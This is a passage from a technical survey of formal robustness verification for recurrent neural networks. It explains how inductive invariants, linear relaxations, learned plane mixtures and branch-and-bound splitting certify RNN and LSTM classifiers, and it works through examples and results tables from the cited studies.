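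This encoding is limited to short sequences because the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of $\delta$ variables. Every ReLU in every copy of the cell may need its own $\delta$, so 32 units and 14 frames give up to 448. Sigmoid, tanh and gate products have no exact encoding of this kind because they aren't piecewise linear.

### Bounds that hold at every step

Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling by borrowing a technique for proving that a program's loop is correct. The technique is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after each pass, which removes the need to follow the loop through every pass. For a recurrent network, the invariant is a bound on the hidden state.

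The running example is a network with one unit, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with initial state 0 and inputs between $-3$ and 3. The goal is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the state entering step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$.

1. **Start.** At $t = 1$ the state is 0, and the bound is also 0.
2. **Induction.** If the state entering step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$, then the state leaving it is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the bound for the next step.
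3. **Property.** The output at step $t$ is at most $3t$, so it is at most 15 during the first five steps.

A verifier for feed-forward networks can carry out both the induction and the final check. Jacoby and colleagues build a "snapshot" network, a single copy of the cell that takes the old state and the step number $t$ as ordinary inputs. The verifier treats $t$ as a real number. To test the induction, it searches for a state that satisfies the bound at step $t$ but leads to a violation at step $t+1$. To test the property, it searches for a state within the bound that produces a forbidden output. If both searches fail, the property holds for the original network. If the second search finds a state, the result is inconclusive, since the network may never reach that state.

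The tool has to find the invariant itself. It considers only bounds of the form $\alpha(t-1)$ and searches for $\alpha$ by bisection. $\alpha$ is too small if the induction fails, and too large if the induction succeeds but the property doesn't follow. For a single unit, the computation needed for one trial doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, because the snapshot network stays the same size.

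With several connected units, this independence is only partial, because each unit's bound relies on the others. Suppose one unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - x)$ with $x \ge -3$. With $h_1 \le 8(t-1)$ and $h_2 \le 0$, its next value is at most $8t$, as the induction requires. If the bound on $h_2$ has to rise to $2(t-1)$, the largest value at step 4 is $3 + 24 + 6 = 33$, which exceeds 32. (The paper says that the proof already fails for sequences of three steps, but the largest value at step 3 is 23 and the bound is 24.)

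To find consistent values of $\alpha$, the tool solves a mixed-integer program with a constraint for each step up to the maximum length. This program covers one layer at a time and was never the bottleneck in the experiments. The paper also suggests including constraints for only some steps, because the verifier checks the induction afterwards anyway.

On a small network that RNSVerify could handle, the tool solved a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also ran 2,850 queries on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps and an $l_\infty$ perturbation of 0.01 on every frame. The tool proved 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of about 5 seconds. The rest were inconclusive.

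Two features of this experiment make the figure better than it would be for real recordings. Each unperturbed input repeated the same 40 numbers at every step, whereas the frames of a voice recording change over time. Each query also tested only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, but a full robustness proof would have to rule out the other 18 speakers too.

The tool proved fewer queries as sequences got longer. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bound keeps rising with $t$, while the neurons' values usually don't. For example, let $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs between $-1$ and 1. The smallest valid slope $\alpha$ is 1, so after 20 steps the bound is 20. But the state never exceeds 2, because if one state is at most 2, the next is at most $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + 1 = 2$.

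A bound that does not depend on $t$ would be better here. Jacoby and colleagues cite an analysis of RNNs trained on cognitive tasks that computes polytopes of this kind by fixed-point iteration. In general, this method starts with a set containing the initial state, adds the states that the network can reach in one more step, and repeats until the set stops growing. The final set contains the state at every step, however long the sequence. No such bounded set exists for the running example, whose state can grow by 3 at every step.

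The experiments cover only vanilla networks with ReLU. Jacoby and colleagues say the technique could be extended to LSTMs and GRUs but leave this to future work and name no obstacle. The induction would work for any cell. In an LSTM that starts from 0, for instance, each entry of the cell state is at most $t$ in absolute value after $t$ steps, because the forget gate can't enlarge the old state and the new content is at most 1. A GRU that starts from 0 always keeps its state between $-1$ and 1. But these bounds hold for any input, so they don't tighten as $\epsilon$ shrinks and would rarely prove robustness. Tighter bounds would require a verifier that can handle multiplication by gates within a single step, which the piecewise-linear encoding can't do exactly.

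## Why the bounds loosen as sequences get longer

Back-substitution, like the linear invariants of Jacoby and colleagues, certifies less as sequences get longer. The recursion for the unrolled network shows exactly where the extra slack comes from.

### Adding up the slack

Take the upper bound on a score $F_j$ in a vanilla RNN. When the verifier reaches step $t$, it replaces each $h_r^{(t)}$ with a line. This raises the expression by $|c_r^{(t)}|$ times the distance between the line and the activation function. Every other operation in the recursion is exact. So if $F_j^U(X)$ is the final linear function of the frames, then for every allowed sequence $X$

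$$F_j^U(X) - F_j(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \sum_{r=1}^{s} |c_r^{(t)}|\; g_r^{(t)}(X).$$

Here $g_r^{(t)}(X) \ge 0$ is the gap between the chosen line and the activation function at the pre-activation the network reaches on $X$. In the two-step ReLU example, the terms at $x_2 = 1$ were $1 \cdot \tfrac13(1 - h_1)$ for the second step and $\tfrac13 \cdot h_1$ for the first.

The slack is at least the value of this sum at the sequence that maximises the score, and at most its value at the sequence that maximises $F_j^U$. The same identity holds for an LSTM, with plane gaps in place of line gaps. The gap of the output product has weight $|\mu_r^{(t)}|$, and the gaps of the forget and input products have weight $|\eta_r^{(t)}|$.

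### How much of an early gap reaches the output

The weight on a gap at step $t$ is the row

$$c^{(t)} = (W_F)_{j,:}\, D^{(m)} U \cdots D^{(t+1)} U,$$

so a gap at the first step passes through $m-1$ copies of the recurrent matrix. The lines for tanh and ReLU have slopes between 0 and 1, which means that the matrices $D$ can't lengthen a row. Each step therefore multiplies the length of the row by at most $\rho = \|U\|_2$, the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which $U$ can lengthen a vector. If the gaps at each step form a vector of length at most $G$, then

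$$\text{slack} \;\le\; \|(W_F)_{j,:}\|_2\; G\, \left(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{m-1}\right).$$

If $\rho < 1$, the sum in brackets is at most $1/(1-\rho)$ for any sequence length, but it grows geometrically if $\rho > 1$. The actual slack may grow more slowly, because $\rho$ describes the worst direction and the slopes in $D$ are often well below 1.

The same condition appears in work on the networks themselves. *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (2022) defines a stable recurrent network by a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that limits the fraction of a difference between two hidden states that remains after one step. Applying this limit at every step bounds how far a perturbation can push the state.

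In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) show the levelling off in practice, although their verifier doesn't use back-substitution. It bounds the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, by solving a convex optimisation problem over matrices. They trained 100 tanh networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks, and penalised the recurrent matrix until its spectral norm fell below 1.

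At sequence length 1, the certified constant was less than 1% above the largest ratio that a gradient search could find. The gap then grew to roughly 30% and stayed there up to length 100. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the gap to relaxations that compound over the steps rather than to a weak search. They also note that an unstable network has no finite constant that holds at every length, because it can keep amplifying a perturbation. For such a network, some of the growth in the bound comes from this amplification, and a better verifier can't remove it.

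### Gaps that widen as slack accumulates

So far we have assumed that $G$ is the same at every step, which is too optimistic. The verifier chooses the lines for step $t$ using intervals that it computed from the lines of earlier steps. Slack from those steps widens the intervals, and wider intervals need looser lines. Ryou and colleagues note this dependence for DeepPoly's relaxations in general.

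A single hidden unit is enough to illustrate both kinds of growth. Suppose each step multiplies the slack in the state by $a$, the slope of the line times the recurrent weight, and adds a gap $g$. Suppose also that each unit of slack entering a step enlarges that step's gap by $\kappa$. The slack $s_t$ in the bound on the state after step $t$ is then

$$s_t = a\, s_{t-1} + (g + \kappa\, s_{t-1}) = (a + \kappa)\, s_{t-1} + g, \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

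The widening of the gaps acts exactly like a larger multiplication factor. The table lists $s_t$ in units of $g$.

| Steps | $a = 0.8$, $\kappa = 0$ | $a = 0.8$, $\kappa = 0.1$ | $a = 0.8$, $\kappa = 0.3$ | $a = 1.2$, $\kappa = 0$ | $a = 1.2$, $\kappa = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 17.6 |
| 14 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 28.0 | 59.2 | 127.9 |
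| limit | 5 | 10 | none | none | none |

With fixed gaps, going from 4 to 14 steps raises the slack by about 60% when $a = 0.8$ and elevenfold when $a = 1.2$. The third column matters most for verification. There the network shrinks any disturbance by a fifth at each step, but the bounds still grow without limit because $a + \kappa$ is 1.1.

Tighter planes help less on long sequences than one might hope. Lin and colleagues shrink the gap of each gate product with DeepPrism, and halving every gap would halve every number in the table. But if $a = 1.2$ and $\kappa = 0$, halving the gaps delays the slack originally reached at step 14 by fewer than four steps. To change the growth rate, a method has to reduce $a$ or $\kappa$. Tighter planes can reduce $\kappa$ if their gaps also grow less as the ranges widen.

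The model is a simplification because real gaps don't grow linearly with slack. Near zero, the gap of tanh grows roughly with the cube of the interval's width, so $\kappa$ is small at first and rises later. Saturation eventually limits the slack of a tanh network, because the chord of tanh gets flatter as the interval widens. Its slope is 0.76 on $[-1, 1]$ and 0.25 on $[-4, 4]$, so a recurrent weight of 1.2 gives $a = 0.91$ on the narrower interval and $a = 0.30$ on the wider one. But by the time the slack stops growing, the two parallel lines around the curve are more than 1 apart, and the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. ReLU doesn't saturate, so its slack has no such limit.

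Error bounds can also grow quickly when a neural network controls a physical system in a loop. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) describes a run of Polar, a verifier that encloses the network in a polynomial plus an error interval. The interval grew from $\pm 0.98$ at the third time step to $\pm 4.47$ at the fourth, and the paper attributes most of the overestimate to the relaxation of the network. One would expect a jump this large in one step when the relaxation has to cover a set that earlier steps have already inflated.

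Verifiers in that field can compute the reachable states one step at a time or several steps at once. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab prove in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2022) that analysing the unrolled system as a whole improves on the step-by-step method, whose errors compound over long horizons. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses longer horizons for the same reason, and notes that they take more computation. Back-substitution follows every expression back to the frames, so it avoids the loss from enclosing the state in a box after each step. However, it still chooses its lines based on intervals, which is how $\kappa$ enters.

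Lin and Hong give a two-step example in which a neuron at step 1 does more harm than one at step 2, which they attribute to its error passing through the recurrent transition before it reaches the output. This explanation is incomplete because the transition shrinks the error when $a$ is below 1, so equal gaps then matter more at later steps. The early neuron can still do more harm because its gap also widens every later interval.

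### Slack in the LSTM's cell state

The LSTM has two routes by which slack travels forward. The direct one is the forget product $\sigma(f_0) \odot c^{(t-1)}$, which doesn't involve a recurrent matrix. Take the earlier example of a forget gate between 0.3 and 0.8 and a cell state between $-1$ and $1$. The averaged McCormick planes bound the product by $0.55\,b \pm 0.25$. Now suppose slack widens the range of the cell state to $[-1-s, 1+s]$. The upper plane becomes

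$$0.55\, b + 0.25\,(1 + s),$$

and at $b = 1 + s$ it reaches $0.8 + 0.8s$. Of the factor 0.8, the slope of the plane accounts for 0.55 and the looser constant for 0.25. These are the $a$ and $\kappa$ of the scalar model, and for any symmetric range they add up to the largest value that the gate can take.

Since a sigmoid stays below 1, slack on this route always shrinks, but it may shrink very slowly. An LSTM that has learned to carry information over long sequences keeps its forget gates near 1, which also preserves the verifier's errors. If the upper end of the gate's range is 0.98, then 14 steps accumulate 12.3 gaps, compared with 14 if nothing were forgotten.

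The other route runs through the hidden state, which feeds all the gates. The recurrent matrices apply again on this route, and the cell state can amplify their effect. A single McCormick plane for the forget product multiplies the gate by an end point of the cell state's range, and the sigmoid's slope is at most $\tfrac14$. With a cell state between $-4$ and $4$, the coefficient of the gate's pre-activation can therefore be as large as 1. A verifier can avoid this coefficient by averaging the planes, but the constant is then larger. Since the cell state can reach $\pm t$ after $t$ steps, both the coefficients and the gaps may increase with length even before any slack is added. Whether an LSTM's bounds level off therefore depends on its trained weights and on $\epsilon$.

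### Certified radii at 4, 7 and 14 frames

Ko and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 frames and trained separate networks for each length. The table gives average $l_\infty$ radii for the networks with 32 hidden units when every frame may change.

| Network | Frames | Pixels per frame | Certified radius | CLEVER estimate | Attack radius | Attack ÷ certified |
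|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 4 | 196 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| Vanilla RNN | 7 | 112 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
| Vanilla RNN | 14 | 56 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| LSTM | 4 | 196 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| LSTM | 7 | 112 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16.0 |
| LSTM | 14 | 56 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |

As sequences grow from 4 to 14 frames, the certified radius falls by more than half for both cells. The attack radius doesn't fall, so the ratio of attack radius to certified radius grows from about 13 to more than 30. Vanilla networks with 64 units follow the same pattern, with ratios of 13.5, 20 and 38.

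Ko and colleagues write that the certified radius, the CLEVER estimate and the attack radius all generally decrease with the number of frames. In the $l_\infty$ rows, only the certified radius decreases. The other two decrease in the $l_2$ rows, but the $l_2$ limit applies to each frame, and frames get shorter as their number $m$ grows. Multiplying the radius by $\sqrt{m}$ gives the change to the whole image. For the vanilla network with 32 units, the total $l_2$ change the attacks needed was almost constant across the three sequence lengths, at 2.75, 2.73 and 2.84. The certified total fell from 0.41 to 0.28 to 0.18.

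The longer networks thus don't appear to be easier to fool, and the shrinking radii are most likely due to slack in the bounds. However, the attack and the CLEVER estimate both rely on gradients, which may become less informative over 14 steps. If so, the attack radius at 14 frames is too large, and some of the apparent slack comes from the attack missing closer adversarial examples.

The comparison also changes several things at once. A network that reads 14 frames sees 56 pixels per frame instead of 196, has a smaller input matrix and was trained separately, so its recurrent weights differ. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. A cleaner test would keep the frame size fixed and lengthen the sequence. Lin and Hong's pen-stroke data come closer to this, since the frames need not shrink as sequences get longer. On those data, a fixed budget of interval splits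 also let the verifier verify fewer additional inputs at greater lengths.

Slack also grows faster than certified radii shrink. The search lowers $\epsilon$ until the slack fits within the margin between the classes, and a smaller $\epsilon$ narrows every interval and shrinks every gap. The slack at a fixed $\epsilon$ can therefore much more than double when the certified radius falls by half.

### Certified share at a fixed perturbation size

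Ryou and colleagues trained LSTMs with one layer of 32 units on MNIST and ran Prover on the first 100 correctly classified images, with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.01 on every frame.

| Frames | Test accuracy | Certified, one plane per bound | Certified, learned mixture of planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 89% | 91% |
| 7 | 96.5% | 56% | 63% |

Three more frames raise the share of failures from 9% to 37%, even with learned planes. Ryou and colleagues conclude that the number of frames affects Prover's precision more than the size of the network does, because precision loss accumulates from frame to frame. Extra LSTM layers also reduce precision, but only when Prover doesn't learn its planes. They tested only two sequence lengths on one architecture, and each frame again shrinks from 196 to 112 pixels in the longer sequence.

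The comparison includes no attack, so some of the images that Prover failed to certify could be vulnerable. Probably few are, because the attacks on Ko and colleagues' 7-frame LSTM needed an average radius of 0.26, 26 times the perturbation that Prover had to rule out.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable, however. Ko and colleagues' LSTM with 7 frames and 32 units had an average certified radius of 0.0165 with a standard deviation of 0.0044, so POPQORN should certify most of its images at 0.01. Prover is tighter than POPQORN on the same network, but it certified only 63% of the images on the 7-frame LSTM in its own evaluation. The networks or the pixel scaling presumably differ. If the networks differ, the results illustrate how much the growth of slack depends on the trained weights.

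### Are early frames really more sensitive?

In another experiment, Ryou and colleagues perturbed one of the seven image slices at a time and searched for each slice's certified radius, using ten images. POPQORN and both versions of Prover gave smaller radii for early slices than for late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers' approximation error, because error from frame 1 passes through all the later frames, while error from frame 7 affects only the last step.

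Ko and colleagues had seen the same tendency in their pen-stroke data and attributed it to the data itself, since moving an early point shifts the rest of the drawing. On this reading, a small certified radius means that part of the digit is sensitive.

If only frame $k$ changes, slack begins at step $k$, so the slack sum has more terms for an earlier frame. The extra terms alone don't make an early frame's radius small. If each step shrank the verifier's ranges, a disturbance from an early frame, slack included, would have faded by the end, and early frames would have the larger radii. Small early radii therefore mean that the verifier's ranges don't fade. Whether the true ranges fade is still an open question, and it is the point on which the two sides disagree. In the scalar model, $a + \kappa$ must be about 1 or more, and Ryou and colleagues' explanation needs the network's own factor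 to be smaller than that.

There is evidence for both readings. The displacement encoding of pen strokes favours Ko and colleagues' reading, but image slices have no equivalent, because changing the pixels of one slice doesn't move the others. MNIST digits also have a blank border about four pixels wide, so when an image is split into seven slices of four rows each, the first and last slices both contain little ink, and the image content doesn't obviously make the first one more sensitive.

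Hamelbeck and Schiffer searched for the pairs of long sequences that produced the greatest difference in output. In their stable networks, these pairs were identical at first and diverged only near the end. Early frames barely affect the output of such a network, so a small certified radius for an early frame would come from the verifier's loose bounds. But these networks modeled a water level, which depends mostly on recent inflows. A digit classifier has to remember its first slices until the end, so its early inputs may still affect the output.

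Separating the explanations requires comparing each frame's true radius with its certified radius. For a small ReLU network, a mixed-integer solver has a fair chance of finding the true radius. A network with 32 units and 7 frames has at most 224 ReLUs, and many of their inputs keep the same sign when only one frame changes.

If the exact radii rise from the first frame to the last as steeply as the certified ones, the network is more sensitive to early frames. If only the certified radii rise, the cause is slack that accumulates in the bounds. Both may contribute, and the ratio of certified to exact radius at each frame would measure how much. For LSTMs, which have no exact encoding, a strong attack on one frame at a time could give an upper limit on each frame's radius, though the attack may be weaker on some frames than on others.

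Training a second network on the slices in reverse order would separate the effect of a slice's content from the effect of its position. If the small radii move with the slices, the image content is probably the cause. If they stay with whichever slices come first, the cause is either the network's memory or the verifier, and the exact radii can show which.

Another check takes less computation and needs no new training. The verifier can run the network once on the sequence that maximises its linear bound, record every gap $g_r^{(t)}$ and sum the products $|c_r^{(t)}|\,g_r^{(t)}$ at each step. The total over all steps is an upper bound on the slack in that frame's certificate, and the per-step sums show which steps contribute most. Ko and colleagues also rank the words of a question by certified radius to find the sensitive ones. The same check would apply to that ranking, since words also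 differ in how many steps follow them.

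## Tightening the bounds by optimisation and splitting

A verifier that fails to certify a sequence can try again with tighter bounds on the same network. It can optimise its lines and planes for the claim it is trying to prove, as Prover does, or split the problem into cases in which the neurons have narrower ranges, as branch-and-bound verifiers do. Many branch-and-bound verifiers also optimise their planes.

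### Why the tightest plane may be the wrong one

The volume between a plane and the surface measures the average gap over a box, but the slack in a bound depends on the gap at one particular input. A plane can therefore leave a small volume between itself and the surface and still be loose at the input that determines the bound.

The best lower line for a ReLU depends on the property being verified. For an input $x \in [-2, 1]$, the smallest-area rule picks the line $0$, which encloses an area of 1.5 with the upper line, compared with 3 for the line $x$. If the verifier needs a lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$, the line $0$ gives $-1$ and the line $x$ gives the true minimum, $0$. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$, the line $0$ gives the true minimum, $-2$, and the line $x$ gives $-4$.

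The same happens with products. Suppose a forget gate $a \in [0.3, 0.8]$ multiplies a cell state $b \in [-1, 1]$, and the verifier needs a lower bound on $ab - 0.5b$. The two lower McCormick planes give $-0.7$ and $-0.8$, while their average gives $-0.3$, the true minimum. All three planes leave the same volume between themselves and the surface $ab$.

For a plain product $ab$, a verifier needs only mixtures of the two McCormick planes. Their maximum is the highest convex surface below $ab$, and every valid lower plane lies on or below one of their mixtures throughout the box. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each bound on a multiplication one trainable weight between 0 and 1 to set the mixture. It adds this method to α,β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN that tunes its relaxations for each claim.

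### Learning a mixture of planes

The surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ also bends along each axis, so two planes aren't always enough. Prover computes five candidates for each bound. It fits one to sample points from the whole box, as before, and the other four to points from the triangles on either side of each diagonal. It then combines them with weights that sum to 1:

$$LB = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \lambda_k\, LB^k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{4} \lambda_k = 1.$$

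Any such mixture is sound, because if every candidate satisfies $LB^k \le f$ on the box, then $\sum_k \lambda_k LB^k \le \sum_k \lambda_k f = f$. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1. On $[-1, 1]$, for example, $0$ and $x$ are valid lower lines for ReLU, but the weights $2$ and $-1$, which sum to 1, give $-x$, which lies above ReLU for negative $x$. Each candidate must also bound $f$ on the whole box, not only on its own triangle. The formula that Ryou and colleagues print imposes the constraints only at points in the triangle, so soundness depends on shifting each candidate by its worst violation over the full box.

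For each wrong class, Prover then searches for weights that prove the margin:

1. It starts from random numbers between $-1$ and $1$ and turns them into weights with the softmax function, whose outputs are positive and sum to 1.
2. It back-substitutes the margin between the correct class and the wrong class using the mixed planes. The negative of this bound is the loss.
3. It adjusts the numbers by gradient descent, for up to 100 rounds, and stops as soon as the bound is positive.

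The optimisation can stop at any point and remain sound, since every intermediate set of weights gives a valid bound. Ryou and colleagues optimise only the output bounds. The intervals that determine the planes therefore seem to keep the values computed with single planes, so the optimisation can choose better planes for a box but can't shrink it.

The optimiser, Adam, starts with a step size of 100 and moves each number by roughly the step size. Softmax turns differences that large into weights close to 0 or 1, so in the experiments Prover probably selects planes more often than it blends them.

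DeepPrism extends the idea with eight ways of dividing the box, from two triangles to sixteen rectangles. Lin and colleagues expect finer divisions to be more precise but need more computation. Their formula requires the weights to sum to 1 but doesn't require them to be non-negative, so soundness depends on the program enforcing that condition.

### The one-cell example, completed

In the small LSTM cell, single planes gave $h_2 - h_1 \ge -0.10$, and the goal was to prove that the difference is positive. For the lower bound on $h_2$, Prover's five candidates reduce to two distinct planes, one through the corner where both variables are smallest and one through the corner where both are largest. The learned weights on them add up to 0.31 and 0.69:

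$$0.31\,(0.04\, o_2 + 0.46\, c_2 + 0.01) + 0.69\,(0.13\, o_2 + 0.63\, c_2 - 0.17) \approx 0.10\, o_2 + 0.58\, c_2 - 0.11.$$

This matches Ryou and colleagues' mixture. They then report $h_2 - h_1 \ge 0.01$, which proves the claim, but don't give the new planes for the other neurons.

The new plane for $h_2$ improves the bound only to $-0.08$. The weakest point moves to $x = -1.2$, where the old planes for unit 1 allow $h_1$ to be as large as 0.144. The true $h_2$ there is 0.134, so even perfect planes for unit 2 would not complete the proof.

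A recalculation confirms that a positive bound is possible. The plane

$$h_1 \le 0.13\, o_1 + 0.20\, c_1 + 0.165$$

is valid for $o_1 \in [-1.2, 1.2]$ and $c_1 \in [-0.76, 0.66]$, a range wide enough to contain every reachable value. Using it, together with a 0.31 to 0.69 mixture of the two corner planes for $c_2$, gives a bound of about $+0.02$. All the bounds are linear in $x$, so their values at the two ends decide the matter.

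| Planes used | Bound at $x = -1.2$ | Bound at $x = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One plane per bound | -0.01 | -0.10 |
| Mixture for $h_2$ only | -0.08 | -0.05 |
| Mixtures for $h_2$ and $c_2$, new plane for $h_1$ | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| True difference | 0.18 | 0.10 |

### How much the mixtures gain

Ryou and colleagues measured the effect on four-frame MNIST classifiers of several sizes, using the same test as in their comparison of sequence lengths (100 images, $\epsilon = 0.01$).

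| Layers | Units per layer | Gate products | Certified, single planes | Certified, learned mixtures | Time with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 384 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 2 | 32 | 768 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 3 | 32 | 1,152 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 1 | 64 | 768 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 1 | 128 | 1,536 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |

Going from one layer to three lowers the share certified with single planes by 24 percentage points but does not lower the share certified with the mixtures. The gap also widens as the perturbation grows. For the two-layer architecture, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.013 cuts the certified share from 73% to 39% with single planes, but only from 92% to 89% with the mixtures.

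It is odd that a deeper network should be easier to certify. Ryou and colleagues hypothesise that extra layers bring more trainable weights, giving the optimiser more combinations to choose from. Their results don't fit this well. The 128-unit network has more gate products than the three-layer one, and training certified no more of its images, though only five were left. The network with seven frames is better evidence against the hypothesis. It has 672 gate products, close to the two-layer network's 768, but training certified only 7 of the 44 images that had failed, compared with 19 of 27 for the two-layer network.

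Depth therefore seems to matter in some way that the number of weights doesn't capture. The deeper networks may have wider true margins, which can't be seen with poorly matched single planes but can be recovered with better ones. For the long sequences, the problem may instead be wide intervals, which the training doesn't change. Attacking each network would help to test the idea about margins. To test the role of the number of weights, one could make all the layers of the deep network share one set of mixture weights and check whether it still reaches 95%.

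### Splitting neurons at zero

Even the best mixture must hold over each neuron's whole range. Splitting divides that range and proves the claim separately on each part. In the two-step ReLU network, splitting the second neuron at zero lowered the bound on $h_2 - h_1$ from $\tfrac43$ to the exact value, 1.

Lin and Hong apply this to recurrent networks that a POPQORN-style analysis has failed to certify:

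1. **Rank.** The verifier scores each hidden neuron at each step with SHAP, a method that credits each input of a function with a share of its output, measured against reference inputs. Here the function is the correct class's score. The verifier keeps only neurons whose interval crosses zero, takes the highest-scoring ones (five in the experiments) and sorts them by time step.
2. **Split.** It takes the earliest neuron on the list that still crosses zero and creates two branches, one with the interval $[l, 0]$ and one with $[0, u]$.
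3. **Recompute.** In each branch, it recomputes the intervals for all later steps and then the output bounds.
4. **Repeat.** If either branch fails, it continues with the next neuron, up to a fixed depth. The input counts as certified only if every branch succeeds.

Splitting early neurons first is a reasonable default because narrowing a state at step $t$ also narrows the pre-activations at steps $t+1, \dots, m$, so the lines at those steps can become tighter. This order does not always work best, as the two-step network shows. The branch $x_1 \le 0$ shrinks the second neuron's interval from $[-1, 2]$ to $[-1, 1]$ and lowers the bound to 1, but the branch $x_1 \ge 0$ keeps the interval $[-1, 2]$ and the bound $\tfrac43$. Splitting the early neuron therefore does not improve the overall bound, whereas splitting the late one solves the problem.

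An early split also takes more computation than a late one. With 14 steps, recomputing the intervals after a split at step 1 takes 104 of the original 105 substitutions per neuron in each branch, compared with 27 after a split at step 12.

The number of branches doubles with each level. Five levels, the limit in the experiments, give up to $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ splits and 32 final cases. A network with 128 units and 45 steps has 5,760 hidden neurons, so each final case comes from splitting at most five of them, fewer than one in a thousand.

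Lin and Hong tested vanilla networks with ReLU and tanh on CIFAR10 photographs cut into 8 to 32 frames and MNIST pen strokes with 30 to 45 steps. They used the first 50 samples of each dataset and limited the perturbation to each frame to an $l_2$ norm of $\epsilon$. For every sample, they raised $\epsilon$ in steps of 0.001 until the verifier failed without splitting, then checked whether it could certify that $\epsilon$ with splitting. The table combines the ReLU and tanh results on pen strokes, so each cell is out of 100 attempts.

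| Steps | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 43 | 19 | 7 |
| 35 | 36 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 40 | 35 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| 45 | 21 | 20 | 9 | 7 |

They call sequence length the dominant factor. On the pen strokes, network width looks at least as important, although it varies eightfold and length only by half. The effect of length is clearer on CIFAR10. For networks with 16 to 64 units, splitting rescued 63% of the failures at 8 frames and 26% at 32. A failure counts as rescued if the certified radius grew by at least 0.001, so these figures don't measure how much robustness splitting adds.

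The analysis took longer with splitting than without it at every sequence length. Tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks because the verifier must compute new lines in each branch. Computing the SHAP scores takes longer as sequences grow, but the verifier does this only once per sample, and Lin and Hong identify the branches as the main source of running time.

The method also applies beyond vanilla networks. In a smaller experiment, Lin and Hong split the sigmoid and tanh gates of LSTMs with 4 to 32 units on MNIST. Zero has no special role for these functions, so the verifier splits at the point that minimises the total area between the bounding lines after the split. Splitting verified 112 of 176 previously failed cases with two frames, and 42 of 200 with seven frames.

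The way the method picks neurons has two weaknesses:

- **SHAP measures influence on the score, not slack.** A neuron can matter a great deal to the classification and still have nearly exact lines. The product of a neuron's coefficient and its gap would measure slack directly. Lin and Hong don't compare SHAP with this or with random selection, so the contribution of the ranking is unknown.
- **Crossing zero is the wrong test for tanh.** Cert-RNN's parallel lines are about 0.16 apart on $[-1, 1]$ but 0.28 apart on $[0, 2]$, an interval that the method would never split.

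### Branching on gate products

Branch-and-bound organises splitting as a search. The verifier keeps a list of unproven cases, bounds each one, discards those it can prove and splits the rest until the list is empty or time runs out. This method is standard for ReLU networks, and GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends it to other nonlinear operations.

A product has two inputs, and GenBaB splits one at a time. Take the gate $a \in [0.3, 0.8]$ and cell state $b \in [-1, 1]$ again, and split $b$ at zero. The averaged lower planes become

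$$ab \ge 0.5a + 0.55b - 0.4 \quad (b \ge 0), \qquad ab \ge -0.5a + 0.55b + 0.15 \quad (b \le 0).$$

The largest gap for each plane is half that of the plane for the whole box. Each plane also depends on the gate, unlike the plane for the whole box, so the gate's contribution can now cancel against other terms.

Splitting $a$ in the middle would have halved the gap too. Which one to split depends on what else each signal feeds into. The cell state enters both the next forget product and the tanh in the output product, so one split of $c^{(t)}$ tightens two relaxations. GenBaB therefore chooses its split points by adding up the looseness of all the operations that follow a neuron. It computes these points in advance and stores them in a table. This took 761 seconds for an LSTM but is only done once per network.

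To decide which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the output bound that each split would give. It updates only the relaxations directly after the neuron, then goes straight to the input using linear bounds saved from the first analysis. This targets the slack more directly than a SHAP score does.

Within a branch, GenBaB also uses the fact that the split condition holds. If the branch assumes $b \ge p$, then for any $\beta \ge 0$ the margin $M$ satisfies

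$$M \ge M - \beta\,(b - p),$$

and the verifier can back-substitute the right-hand side and tune $\beta$. The extra term penalises inputs that belong to the other branch. Lin and Hong's procedure, as they describe it, only narrows the interval, so its bounds still have to cover those inputs. GenBaB saves time elsewhere by leaving the intervals of all other neurons unchanged after a split. It therefore gives up the main advantage of early splits, the narrower intervals at later steps, in return for branches that a graphics processor can bound in large batches.

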